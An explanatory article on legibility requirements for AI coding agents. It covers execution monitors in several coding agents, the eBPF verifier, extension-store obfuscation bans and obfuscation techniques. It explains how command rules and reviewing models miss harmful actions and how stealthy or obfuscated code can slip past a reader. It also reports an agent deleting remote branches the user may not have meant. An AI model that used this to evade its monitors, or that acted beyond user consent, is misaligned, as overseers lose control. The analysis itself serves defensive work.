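# Requiring Legible Code from AI Agents Before It Runs

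## What a legibility requirement asks of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A coding agent's main tools are a file editor and a shell, a text interface for giving a computer commands, so the agent can write a program and run it within seconds, often before anyone has read any of it. A legibility requirement guards against this by allowing code to run only if the person or system checking it can follow it. The requirement blocks even correct code if the checker cannot tell that it would work.

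Programmers have long asked colleagues to read their changes before adopting them, but agents have increased the amount of code to review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, 140 of 202 respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate. As a result, software now does much of the checking, and anyone who requires readable code has to specify whether it must be readable by people, by software, or by both.

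### From writing to running

Suppose a user stores 32 on/off settings as the bits of a single number and asks an agent how many are on. The agent writes a short program in C, saves it, and then issues a shell command to compile and run it. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, treats saving and running as separate actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project folder go through without review because the user can inspect them later in the project's history. The shell command does require review.

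The execution check happens after the agent writes that command and before the computer runs it, which is where Anthropic's documentation places it. The monitor is whatever judges the command at that point. It can let the code run, refuse it, ask a person, or ask the agent to rewrite it.

In Claude Code, a rewrite starts with a refusal and has no separate setting. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person, and if no person is available, the process stops. A user can also send work back by answering "No" and typing a comment, which the agent receives as the reason.

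A legibility requirement is bearable because an agent can rewrite illegible code. The programmer who wrote a confusing routine may have left the company years ago, but an agent is still available and can produce another version at once. The monitor has to check that version from the beginning, however, because it is a new program.

### One task, two programs

The question about settings comes down to counting the 1s in a 32-bit number. Anderson (1997), in *Bit Twiddling Hacks*, an online collection of low-level programming tricks, gives several ways to do it. Here are two of them, lightly adapted, where `n` is the number (an unsigned one) and `count` ends up holding the answer. The first is a plain loop:

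```c
count = 0;
while (n != 0) {
    count = count + (n & 1);
    n = n >> 1;
}
```

The other version has no branches, meaning no point at which the program chooses between continuing and stopping:

```c
n = n - ((n >> 1) & 0x55555555);
n = (n & 0x33333333) + ((n >> 2) & 0x33333333);
n = (n + (n >> 4)) & 0x0F0F0F0F;
count = (n * 0x01010101) >> 24;
```

The symbol `>>` shifts a number's bits to the right, and `&` keeps a 1 only where both numbers have one. For example, 182 is 10110110 in binary. The loop adds the rightmost bit to `count`, shifts everything one place right, and repeats until the number is 0. The bits arrive in the order 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, so over eight rounds `count` goes through 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and finally 5, which is the answer.

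The branch-free version works on all the bits at once. *Counting Bits*, a chapter of *Hacker's Delight*, describes how the program first replaces each pair of bits with their sum, then adds neighbouring pairs to get counts for groups of four, and so on. The constants are masks, patterns that pick out alternate groups. In binary, 0x55555555 is 0101 repeated eight times, and 0x33333333 is 0011 repeated eight times. The hardest step to follow is the subtraction in the first line, which counts the 1s in each pair. A pair with left bit *a* and right bit *b* has the value 2*a* + *b*, so subtracting *a* leaves *a* + *b*.

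| After | Lowest eight bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10110110 | the number 182 |
| Line 1 | 01 10 01 01 | pairs contain 1, 2, 1 and 1 |
| Line 2 | 0011 0010 | groups of four contain 3 and 2 |
| Line 3 | 00000101 | the whole byte contains 5 |

The fourth line adds the counts from all four bytes of the 32-bit number and moves the total into place. Three of those counts are zero here, so the answer is again 5.

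The mask version always takes 12 operations. *Counting ones in a binary number*, a teaching note from the University of Miami, gives 160 for a loop that visits all 32 positions. Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time, as Anderson warns, and many processors now have a single instruction for counting ones. The mask version is fast, but few people can see what the masks do. The programmer Brett Slatkin needed this function, and in *Cool list of bit twiddling hacks* (2013) he compared the mask version with another short loop, from a standard C textbook. The loop made sense to him, but he wrote of the mask version, "The other one is insane."

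### Three readers

Slatkin is one kind of reader. The monitor at an execution check may instead be another AI model or an analysis program that applies fixed rules to the text.

Claude Code's analysis program splits shell commands into parts and compares them with lists of what to deny, ask about and allow. It can fail to parse a command that a developer would easily understand. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of `npm test &&`, an ordinary test command with a stray connector at the end, which a rule that normally allows such commands no longer approves. For the same reason, commands longer than 10,000 characters always go to a person in the mode where people approve actions. The rules treat the two bit-counting programs identically because they match the text of the shell command, which is the same whether it runs the loop or the masks.

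A separate model can review an agent's actions in the user's place, as in Anthropic's auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the reviewing model is instructed to judge the file's contents. There is some dispute about how such a model compares with a person as a reader of code. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the indentation, spacing and line breaks that people rely on and asked ten models to fill in missing code. Average performance hardly changed. One model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.1% of the problems with the layout and 80.0% without it. This is indirect evidence about monitors, because the models were completing code rather than checking it.

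*Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) provides a closer test in a pilot study of small C++ patterns that reliably mislead programmers. Several patterns did not measurably reduce models' accuracy in predicting a program's output, including reliance on the order in which a language applies its operators, which Anderson's original mask code also exploits. But when a number was written in octal (base-eight) notation, ChatGPT's correct predictions fell from five out of five to two. The same models explained nearly all the code correctly in words. With only five snippets per pattern, the figures are fragile, but the gap matters because a monitor can explain fluently and accurately what a program is for and still be wrong about what it will output.

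There is also evidence that models and programmers respond similarly to confusing code. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) found that the points where code was least predictable to a model tended to coincide with brain signals of confusion in programmers. This is compatible with the pilot study, because a model may still get a line right when the line is hard to predict.

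### The two halves of legibility

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines legibility in a way that fits all three readers. Outputs are legible to a reader who accepts the correct ones (completeness) and is not fooled by incorrect ones that look similar (soundness). A monitor can easily achieve completeness alone by approving all code, or soundness alone by refusing all of it.

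The mask version shows why the second half is the harder test. Suppose a typo changes the last digit of the first 0x33333333 to a 1. The program still returns 5 for 182, but it returns 0 for 3, which has two 1s in binary. A reader who accepted the correct version because it looked right would very probably accept this one too, so the correct version was never legible to that reader. A reader is much more likely to notice a comparable typo in the loop, such as `n & 2` for `n & 1`.

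A check produces a false alarm when it stops harmless code and a miss when it lets harmful code through. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Anthropic's reviewing model uses a quick filter, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 real actions that had overstepped what users wanted. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

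Kirchner and colleagues worked with school mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Code awaiting an execution check could also do damage if it runs, so it helps to distinguish legibility from three properties that people often confuse with it.

Code is correct if it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Reading the code is only one way to check this. The computer scientist Randal Bryant tested almost everything in Anderson's collection with a verification program, and Anderson ran the rest on every possible 32-bit input.

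Safe code does nothing its user would object to, so whether code is safe depends partly on facts outside it. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them. Such a command is easy to understand, but the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it, an error that clearer code would not have prevented.

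Familiarity is the property most easily mistaken for legibility. A specialist may recognise 0x55555555, know exactly what the routine is for, and still approve a copy in which one digit of that constant is wrong.

### Why code is hard to read

Code can be difficult to understand for several reasons. The broadest is that it takes a form the reader doesn't expect. The mask version does so for speed, but other code may do so because it uses an advanced language feature or because its author has odd habits. Agents seem no worse than people in this respect so far. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) reports that Python code written by coding agents spans much the same range of sophistication as human code, although some contributions, particularly new features and bug fixes, contain highly advanced constructs.

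Minified code is code that a tool has shortened to save space, typically by removing layout and often by cutting names to a letter or two. People have trouble following it. Another tool can restore the layout but not the original names.

Here, "machine-generated code" means the output of a conventional tool, such as a compiler that translates one programming language into another, rather than code written by a model. This output wasn't intended for people to read, so it makes more sense to read the source the tool worked from.

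Programmers obfuscate code, by hand or with a tool, to make it hard to understand without changing what it does, commonly to protect it from copying or tampering. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) draws on a test in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of functions under 15 lines long. The students were right about 40% of the time on the original code and 31% under the heaviest obfuscation. When the obfuscation gave variables misleading names, beginners' accuracy dropped from 34% to 26%, while that of the most experienced students rose from 40% to 56%, though these subgroups were small.

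A monitor can see that code is hard to read but has to guess why. A rule that rejects any code the monitor cannot follow therefore treats a clever optimisation, a compressed web script and deliberately disguised code the same way.

### The case for the requirement and the case against

The argument for the requirement is that a monitor cannot check code it does not understand. If it approves such code, it has relied on something else, such as the author's reputation or account of the code. Anthropic strips the agent's commentary from what its reviewing model sees, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The code is then the main evidence of what the agent is about to do, and it is of little use if the monitor cannot interpret it. Refusing code also does little harm when the author can try again immediately. Anthropic says a false alarm leads to a single retry, and in the pilot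 by van de Wetering and colleagues, the models removed most of the confusing patterns on request, with trouble mainly where the change depended on surrounding code. Models are also unlikely to write legible code unless asked, since Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model only to get answers right can make its solutions harder for people to check.

Critics can object that a strict rule would discard the mask version of the bit counter, which has passed tests more thorough than any reading, in favour of a slower loop. The rule would also do nothing about underhanded code, which looks plain and honest but does something its reader would not accept. And reading may deserve less trust than the rule places in it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review of agents' code provides no genuine assurance and that agents should do the reviewing. Anthropic's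 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers some support. It describes a trial with 1,053 paid testers in which the text of one routine permission request changed, partway through a coding session, to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's reviewing model stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects. Even so, about six in seven approved a command whose danger was plainly visible on the screen.

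## Checks that already refuse code they cannot read

Several widely used systems already refuse code because a checker cannot follow it. Coding agents apply this rule to shell commands, the Linux kernel to programs that run inside it, and Google's extension store to obfuscated code. NASA engineers and US election officials have written readability into standards for critical software. These systems differ in what they treat as code a checker cannot follow, and only some of them establish anything about what the code will do.

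### Shell commands that an agent's rules cannot parse

Claude Code splits a shell command at connectors such as `&&` and `;`, and runs it without asking the user only if every part qualifies on its own. A part qualifies if a user's rule allows it or if it is on a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls`, which lists files. A prohibition applies if any part of the command matches it, even a part nested inside a loop.

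All this depends on finding the parts of a command. When Claude Code cannot parse a command, or the command is too long to analyse, it asks the user, even if a rule allows one part of the command. Engineers say a check fails closed if it treats an unclear result as a no, just as an electric lock fails closed if it stays shut during a power cut. This policy accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. The user may lose a few seconds reviewing a harmless command with a stray connector, but a parser that failed open would allow the very commands it could not interpret.

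OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stops interpreting much sooner. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by simple connectors. Given `git add . && rm -rf /`, it finds two commands, so a rule allowing `git add` does not also allow the deletion. But if the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection (which sends output to a file), Codex treats the whole script as one item, and a rule that allows a command inside it no longer applies. The threshold reflects how far OpenAI is willing to rely on a parser. It has little to do with what people find confusing, since experienced developers read loops and wildcards easily.

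Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, asks for confirmation whenever it detects a redirection, unless the user has a rule that allows the command and expressly permits redirection. According to Google's *Policy engine*, when nobody is there to ask, the agent treats "ask the user" as "deny", which is a strict form of failing closed. A check that asks a person is only as reliable as that person's attention, which proved weak in Anthropic's trial.

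The makers of these rules acknowledge a weakness in them. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, approves a compound command automatically only if every part matches a rule that allows it. But Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the feature as a best-effort convenience and warns users not to treat it as a security boundary, partly because the parser may overlook part of a command. The parser also reads commands for two other shells, zsh and fish, with a grammar written for bash. If a parser misreads a command without registering an error, the check does not fail closed, so the policy covers only the failures that the checker detects. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own rules, because they match the text of a command and the same program can be run with different text. Both companies recommend adding a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network however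 the command is written.

The rule about unparsed commands applies only in Claude Code's manual mode, where people approve actions. Anthropic now starts terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, where the reviewing model does most of the approving. Commands inside a sandbox can also run without a request for approval.

### How the eBPF verifier reads a program

The most demanding check of this kind is in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which directly controls memory and hardware. A mistake there can crash the whole machine. In 2014 Linux gained eBPF, which loads small programs into the running kernel, for instance to filter network traffic or measure performance. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full. Before the kernel accepts a program, a component called the verifier must prove that the program is safe.

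"Safe" here means that the program touches only memory it is allowed to use, treats each piece of data as the type it is, and releases every lock and block of memory it takes. It must also finish, and it must not leak kernel addresses to ordinary software.

Developers usually write eBPF programs in C or Rust. A compiler translates the source into bytecode, a compact list of simple instructions, and the verifier checks the bytecode. Indentation, comments and local variable names don't affect the verifier's decision.

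The verifier first maps how control can pass from one instruction to the next, and it rejects a program that contains instructions nothing can reach. Then it simulates the program from the first instruction. At each step it records whether each register (a slot that holds one value) is still empty or could hold a number or a pointer (a memory address). It rejects a program that reads a register before anything has written to it or uses an ordinary number as an address.

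The verifier keeps a range of possible values for each number. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) illustrates this with small numbers. If a register holds a value between 2 and 6 and the program adds 10, the new range is 12 to 16. Tests narrow the range. If a register holds a value between 5 and 15 and the program tests whether it exceeds 10, the verifier follows both branches, with a range of 11 to 15 on one and 5 to 10 on the other. The verifier also tracks individual bits. If a number in binary is 01x0, where x is unknown, it must be 4 or 6, so a range of 2 to 6 narrows to 4 to 6.

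The verifier uses these records to decide whether a memory access is safe. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes a program that reads the thirteenth and fourteenth bytes of a network packet. The verifier accepts the read because the program has already checked that the packet contains at least 14 bytes. Without that check, the verifier would reject the read even if every packet on the network were long enough.

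Each test whose outcome the verifier cannot predict splits the path in two, so twenty independent tests in a row produce more than a million paths. To save work, the verifier compares its current record with earlier ones from the same instruction. If a record it has already accepted covers every current possibility, it skips the rest of the path. It works through each round of a loop with a known limit, and it permits a loop without one only when the program uses special kernel functions that guarantee the loop will end. The verifier also caps the number of instructions it will examine across all paths, and it rejects any program that reaches the cap, even if nothing is wrong with the program.

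If verification fails, the kernel does not load the program. The author gets an error code and, on request, the verifier's log. There is no prompt to approve the program anyway, so this refusal is firmer than any of the coding agents' prompts.

### Why it refuses safe programs

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do something unsafe. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 work on whether programs halt. A checker that always gives an answer and never approves an unsafe program must therefore reject some safe ones. The verifier rejects more safe programs than the theory requires because it runs inside the kernel while a program is loading, so it has to be quick and uses approximations that lose information.

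*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example. A program has a buffer, a block of memory, with room for 800 bytes. It writes one record at the start and a second directly after it, and it limits the second to the remaining space. If the first record takes 300 bytes, the second can take at most 500, so it cannot run past the end of the buffer. The same holds for any other length, and a person can see this almost at once.

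The verifier, however, stores the starting position and the maximum length of the second record as two separate ranges. The position lies between 0 and 800. The length also lies between 0 and 800. When the verifier adds them to find where the record might end, it gets a range of 0 to 1,600, and it rejects the program for possibly writing beyond the buffer. It has no record that one number shrinks as the other grows. More precise methods exist, but running them in the kernel would be slow and would add a good deal of code that everyone has to trust. (Cai and colleagues work on an alternative, in which the program arrives with a proof of its own safety.)

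Other refusals concern code that can never run. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe a register whose known bits show that it holds exactly 15, although its recorded range is still 0 to 15. The program checks whether the value is 10 or less. An older version of the verifier used only the range, so it could not rule out either result and followed the impossible branch. There the range and the bits contradicted each other, so the verifier reset the range to all possible values, which could make safe code on that branch look dangerous.

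Faults of this kind have affected Linux for more than three years, and one of them caused an outage. After a machine rebooted, the kernel refused valid programs belonging to Cilium, a widely used networking tool. Failing closed protected the kernel, but an entire cluster of machines lost its connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues have since built a check that detects such contradictions and abandons the impossible branch. The check adds about 1.5% in verification overhead, and the main Linux kernel has adopted its central operation.

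### What developers do about the refusals

The best evidence on the burden to programmers comes from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*. They searched the change histories of popular eBPF projects, including Cilium, and found 72 changes that developers had made to get past the verifier. They confirmed that the original program was safe in every case.

The most common remedy, in 27 of the 72, was to split a program into smaller ones or simplify it until it fitted within the verifier's limits. In another 22 cases developers altered the source so that the compiler would produce bytecode the verifier accepted, and in 15 they rearranged code to help the verifier keep track of values. Nine involved bugs in the verifier itself. (With one last case the categories come to 74, possibly because the study also discusses two examples from research projects.)

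One of those research projects, BMC, speeds up a popular data-caching system by answering some requests inside the kernel. Its design called for two programs, but its developers had to split them into seven to satisfy the verifier. The seven programs hand control from one to the next and have to store shared information where the next one can find it. Loops over a packet's contents still exceeded the limits, so the developers had to cap the amount of data BMC could handle. Linux has since raised the limit that forced the split.

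Smaller, simpler programs are often easier for people to read too, so some of these changes may have helped everyone, but others clearly did not. In one Cilium case, the C code read an address from a field that the kernel declares as a 32-bit number. The compiler copied the address in a way that made the verifier treat it as a plain number and reject the next memory access. The developers fixed this by replacing an ordinary line of C with hand-written assembly, which the compiler leaves alone. The verifier accepted the new version, which did the same thing as before but was harder for people to read.

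These cases also show that whether the verifier accepts a program depends on more than what the program does. Jia and colleagues note that many eBPF programs pass only at one compiler setting, and Cai and colleagues point out that small changes that don't affect a program's behaviour can cause the verifier to reject it. The study doesn't measure how often this happens, since its authors found the changes by keyword and have no count of programs that passed without trouble. They are also proposing a replacement for the verifier. Still, the study documents 72 cases of experienced developers reworking safe code, which are hard to dismiss.

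### Refusals that do not explain themselves

A refusal is easier to accept if the programmer can find out what to change. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected 936 reports of verifier problems from developers' questions, project histories and the kernel's tests. They rebuilt the programs on one version of Linux and got 235 rejections. The program had a bug in 191 of these, while in the other 44 the source was correct and the fix was needed in the compiler, the machine's setup or the verifier. Since people tend to report the rejections that puzzle them, these proportions may not hold for eBPF programs in general.

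The error codes were not much help. In 47% of the rejections the code was EINVAL, which means only "invalid argument". The text messages were more specific but still ambiguous. The most frequent one, about an invalid memory access, appeared in 28 rejections with nine different underlying causes. The message identifies the instruction where the verifier stopped, but the mistake is usually earlier, where the program lost information the verifier needed, such as the fact that a certain value is an address within a packet.

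Zheng and colleagues wrote a tool that works backwards through the log to find that earlier point. To test whether it helped language models, they gave three models 75 rejected programs to repair, and counted a repair only if the new version passed the verifier and still did its job. Qwen3.6 27B, a mid-sized model, repaired 22 programs at the first attempt with the raw log and 38 with the tool's explanation. A second attempt raised those figures to 30 and 44. A much smaller model repaired none with the raw log and eight with the explanation.

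The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, which would probably do better. But it bears on the argument that a legibility requirement adds little work because an agent can always rewrite its code. How much work a rewrite takes depends on whether the refusal identifies the problem, and "I could not follow this" is about as informative as the generic error code EINVAL. A monitor that identifies the line it could not follow and the information missing there should get a usable second version more often.

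### What a pass from the verifier means

Gbadamosi and colleagues illustrate eBPF with a short program that discards all incoming traffic of one common type, UDP. The verifier accepts it because it cannot corrupt the kernel's memory or run forever, although on the wrong machine it would cut off many services. The verifier tests for those two faults and does not check that a program's output is correct. The mask version of the bit counter would also pass easily, since it has no loop and touches no memory. So would the copy with the mistyped constant, which counts wrongly.

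Even the narrower promise holds only if the verifier is correct. Gbadamosi and colleagues warn that a logical error in it can let an unsafe program into the kernel, and that its developers change it substantially with every release. As of 2024, nobody had formally proved the whole verifier sound, but a project called Agni has proved its rules for arithmetic and jumps correct in versions of Linux as recent as 7.1.

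Jia and colleagues add that eBPF's safety model assumes no adversary. Administrators with full rights over the machine install the programs, and the verifier is meant to catch their mistakes. A monitor checking an AI agent's code may not be able to make the same assumption about the agent.

### The Chrome Web Store's ban on obfuscation

Extensions are small programs, mainly in JavaScript, that add features to the Chrome browser, and many can read and change the pages a user visits. In October 2018, Google announced in the Chromium Blog post *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* that its Chrome Web Store would no longer allow extensions with obfuscated code. The ban applied to new submissions immediately. Developers had 90 days to update existing extensions, after which Google would remove any that did not comply. The ban covers the code in an extension's package and any code it fetches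 from the web.

One reason Google gave was that over 70% of the malicious and policy-violating extensions it was blocking contained obfuscated code, though this figure doesn't show how many obfuscated extensions were harmless. Another was that obfuscation greatly complicated the closer reviews it was introducing for extensions that request powerful permissions. Google told developers who wanted to protect their work that obfuscation offers little protection, because JavaScript runs on the user's own machine, where a determined person can reverse-engineer it. Obfuscated code also runs more slowly and takes up more space.

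Google still allowed minification, including shortened names and merged files, on the grounds that minified code usually runs faster and is much easier to review than obfuscated code. The boundary is slightly awkward because both kinds of code often use short, meaningless names. Google distinguishes them largely by purpose, describing obfuscation as mainly a way to conceal what code does, and a reviewer has to infer that purpose from how the code looks.

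The store's later policy explicitly forbids developers to obfuscate code or conceal an extension's functionality, but still permits minification. For extensions in the newer Manifest V3 format, a reviewer must also be able to discern the full functionality easily from the submitted code. This comes close to a legibility requirement in the sense used here, because it depends on what a reader can work out and not only on which techniques the author used.

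An extension can comply with the ban on unreadable code and still misuse people's data. The ban protects against this only by giving the reviewer a better chance of noticing it.

### Written standards for critical software

In 2006 Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published *The Power of 10*, ten rules for safety-critical programs in C. Holzmann thought that existing standards had too many rules, often more than a hundred, and that programmers largely ignored them because tools could not check most of them. He thought ten strict rules that software could mostly enforce would probably achieve more.

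Some of the ten rules concern form. A function should fit on one printed page, or about 60 lines. Others keep programs simple enough for tools to analyze: functions may not call themselves, the program may not request new memory after startup, and every loop must have a fixed upper limit that a tool can easily prove. A loop breaks this rule if the tool cannot prove its limit, even if the loop would always stop.

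This is much the same policy as the eBPF verifier's, but programmers learn of it before they start writing. Holzmann extends it to warnings from compilers and analysers. A programmer who believes a warning is mistaken should still rewrite the code until the warning disappears, because people have often dismissed a warning and discovered much later that it was right. However, any change to working code can introduce a fault.

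The standard for US voting systems relies more on human readers. The Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, issues the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, and accredited laboratories examine manufacturers' source code against them. The 2005 edition requires names that make the program easier to read, with nouns for objects and verbs for functions, and any two names must differ by more than one character. It forbids single-letter names except for loop counters. Its default coding conventions also require a name or an explanatory comment for any constant other than 0 and 1. The 2021 edition states a more general aim, that logic be clear, meaningful and well structured.

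If the laboratory finds a violation, the manufacturer must correct it to obtain federal certification. The guidelines are voluntary because each state decides whether to require certification.

### Appearance and behaviour

The mask version of the bit counter, correct but hard to read, shows how differently these checks treat the same piece of code.

| Check | What it examines | On failure | The mask version |
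|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's command rules | The text of a shell command | Asks the user | Same result as the loop, because the rules see only the command |
| eBPF verifier | Bytecode | Kernel does not load the program | Passes |
| Chrome Web Store | An extension's code | Google rejects or removes the extension | Passes, since its purpose is speed |
| Power of Ten | C source, mostly with tools | Programmer rewrites | No forbidden construct |
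| 2005 voting guidelines | Source code, read by a laboratory | Manufacturer corrects the code | Fails until the author renames `n` and explains the masks |

Code that is easy for a tool to analyse can still baffle a person. The masks, if anything, fit Holzmann's rules better than the readable loop does, because they need no loop, whereas `while (n != 0)` might have to become a loop that counts to 32 before a tool could easily prove its limit.

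Of these checks, only the eBPF verifier and Holzmann's rules on loops and memory test how a program will behave. They can do so because the behaviours they test, staying within memory and eventually stopping, are narrow and exactly defined. The command rules, the Chrome ban and the voting guidelines test the code's appearance, so passing them is not direct evidence of how it will behave. They help the person or model that reads the code next.

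The voting guidelines help that reader most. Renaming `n` to `settings` would satisfy the naming rule without making the masks any clearer, but the comments on the constants would help. If a comment explains that 0x33333333 selects alternate pairs of bits, a careful reviewer can work out what the constant should be and catch a wrong digit, which none of the automated checks in the table would do. But the author also wrote the comment, so a reviewer who does not trust the author has to check it too.

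## How obfuscation works and how far it can be undone

A ban on obfuscated code matters less if a monitor can turn the code back into something readable. Google, which bans such code from its extension store, also runs a system that scans millions of scripts a day for one common kind of obfuscation and reverses it. How well reversal works depends on whether the obfuscation hid information in a way that a tool can undo or deleted it.

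### What each technique takes from the reader

The binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, use a textbook Java function for it as their example. Here it is, lightly adapted:

```java
int binomialCoefficient(int n, int k) {
    if (k > n - k) k = n - k;
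    int result = 1;
    for (int i = 0; i < k; i++)
        result = result * (n - i) / (i + 1);
    return result;
}
```

With 5 and 2 as inputs, the loop runs twice. It multiplies 1 by 5 and divides by 1, then multiplies 5 by 4 and divides by 2, which gives 10.

The simplest technique is renaming, for example replacing `binomialCoefficient` with `f` and `result` with `c`. The program runs as before because the computer only needs names to be consistent, but the reader loses the author's description of what the function is for. When Rong and colleagues asked a model to predict the output of the original program, it recognised the name, recalled the formula and answered correctly without working through the loop. Given a version with new names, dead code and altered control flow, the model again answered correctly, but it traced the program step by step, which took much more work.

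Another technique encodes the text inside a program, such as file names, web addresses and messages, and rebuilds it only when the program runs. In JavaScript this can also hide which built-in functions a program uses, because a programmer can write `console.log` as `console["log"]` and then encode the word "log". *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 JavaScript techniques, including one that can write any program with only six punctuation characters. In that scheme the letter "a" is `(![]+[])[+!![]]`. The first part produces the word "false", the second part produces the number 1, and the character at position 1, counting from 0, is "a". Losing readable text may be the most serious loss for a monitor, since the text often shows which file a program will open or which site it will contact.

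Control-flow flattening takes away the order of events. It cuts a function into pieces, shuffles them, and adds a variable that determines which piece runs next. This is the binomial function again, renamed and flattened:

```java
int f(int a, int b) {
    int c = 1, d = 0, s = 3;
    while (true) {
        switch (s) {
            case 1: c = c * (a - d) / (d + 1); d++; s = 4; break;
            case 2: return c;
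            case 3: if (b > a - b) b = a - b; s = 4; break;
            case 4: s = (d < b) ? 1 : 2; break;
        }
    }
}
```

With 5 and 2, the pieces run in the order 3, 4, 1, 4, 1, 4, 2, and the answer is still 10. The original loop is still there, but a reader has to follow `s` to find it.

Dead code, which never runs or has no effect on the result, makes it harder to tell which lines matter. Obfuscators often place it behind an opaque predicate, a condition that always has the same result but looks as if it could vary. For example, code that runs only if `n * (n + 1)` is odd will never run, because one of two consecutive integers is always even. A reader who doesn't notice this has to treat the code behind the condition as live.

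Obfuscators can also complicate arithmetic. They can replace `x + y` with the equal expression `(x ^ y) + 2 * (x & y)`, where `^` marks the bits in which two numbers differ. The mask version of the bit counter uses the same sort of bit manipulation, but here its only purpose is to confuse readers.

### Potency, resilience, cost and stealth

In papers from 1997 and 1998, Christian Collberg, Clark Thomborson and Douglas Low proposed four measures for judging obfuscation. Potency is how much harder the program becomes for a person to understand. Resilience is how well the obfuscation withstands a tool designed to undo it, which depends on how hard the tool is to build and how long it takes to run. Cost is the extra time and memory the obfuscated program needs. Stealth is how well the altered code blends in with the code around it.

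A technique can do well on one measure and badly on another. The opaque predicate above might puzzle a person for a while, but it has little resilience, because a tool that applies the rule about consecutive numbers can delete the code behind it. A tool can also undo flattening by following `s` and putting the pieces back in order. Conventional tools often do this with formulas that stand for many possible inputs at once. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) notes that the computation these methods need grows rapidly as the control flow becomes more complex.

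Renaming adds no work when the program runs, and a tool can only guess the original names because nothing in the program depends on them. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tested three open-weight models on code from 51 Java projects. The models scored up to 91.56% at spotting which names a tool had replaced, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but the best setup recovered only 16.42% of the original names exactly. Some of the wrong guesses, such as `logger` for `log`, would serve a reader just as well.

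Language models complicate these measures. Collberg and colleagues defined potency as how much an obfuscation confuses a human reader, so it has to be measured again for each model used as a monitor. Models also reduce the work of building a deobfuscation tool, since a general-purpose model can try to undo a technique that nobody has written a tool for.

Stealth is the measure that matters most to a legibility requirement. The flattened function is obviously strange, so a monitor that refuses code it cannot follow can reject it without undoing the obfuscation. Underhanded code is harder to catch because it relies on stealth and may use none of the techniques above.

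### What theory rules out

Rice's theorem, proved by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, is about what programs do rather than how their text looks. If some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behavior. The theorem generalizes the result that forces the eBPF verifier to reject some safe programs.

The proof shows that such a procedure would also solve Turing's halting problem. Suppose a monitor could always tell whether a program will delete a file. Take any program that only does arithmetic, and add a line at the end that deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if the arithmetic finishes, so the monitor could also tell whether the original program halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can always do that.

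This applies equally to readable and obfuscated programs. A monitor can avoid the problem as the verifier does, by rejecting a program when it cannot determine the answer. It can also check something narrower, such as whether the program deletes a file within one minute on a particular input, by running the program in a sandbox.

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can work perfectly on every program. The code of a perfectly obfuscated program would reveal nothing that an observer couldn't learn by feeding the program inputs and looking at the results.

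Their proof relies on specially constructed programs. One of these contains a secret input and a secret answer. It returns the answer if it receives the secret input and returns 0 otherwise. A companion program takes the code of another program, runs it on the secret input, and returns 1 if the secret answer comes out. Someone who can only try inputs on the first program will almost certainly never find the secret one, so the program will look as if it always returns 0. But someone who has its code, however scrambled, can give that code to the companion and get a 1. The code therefore reveals something that its inputs and outputs do not. (Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one.)

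This is little practical help to a monitor, because a guarantee that some artificial programs will leak some information does not make an ordinary obfuscated script understandable.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are equally long and give the same output for every input, no efficient method should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. The loop and mask versions of the bit counter would be such a pair if someone padded the shorter one. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct such an obfuscator, assuming that several well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

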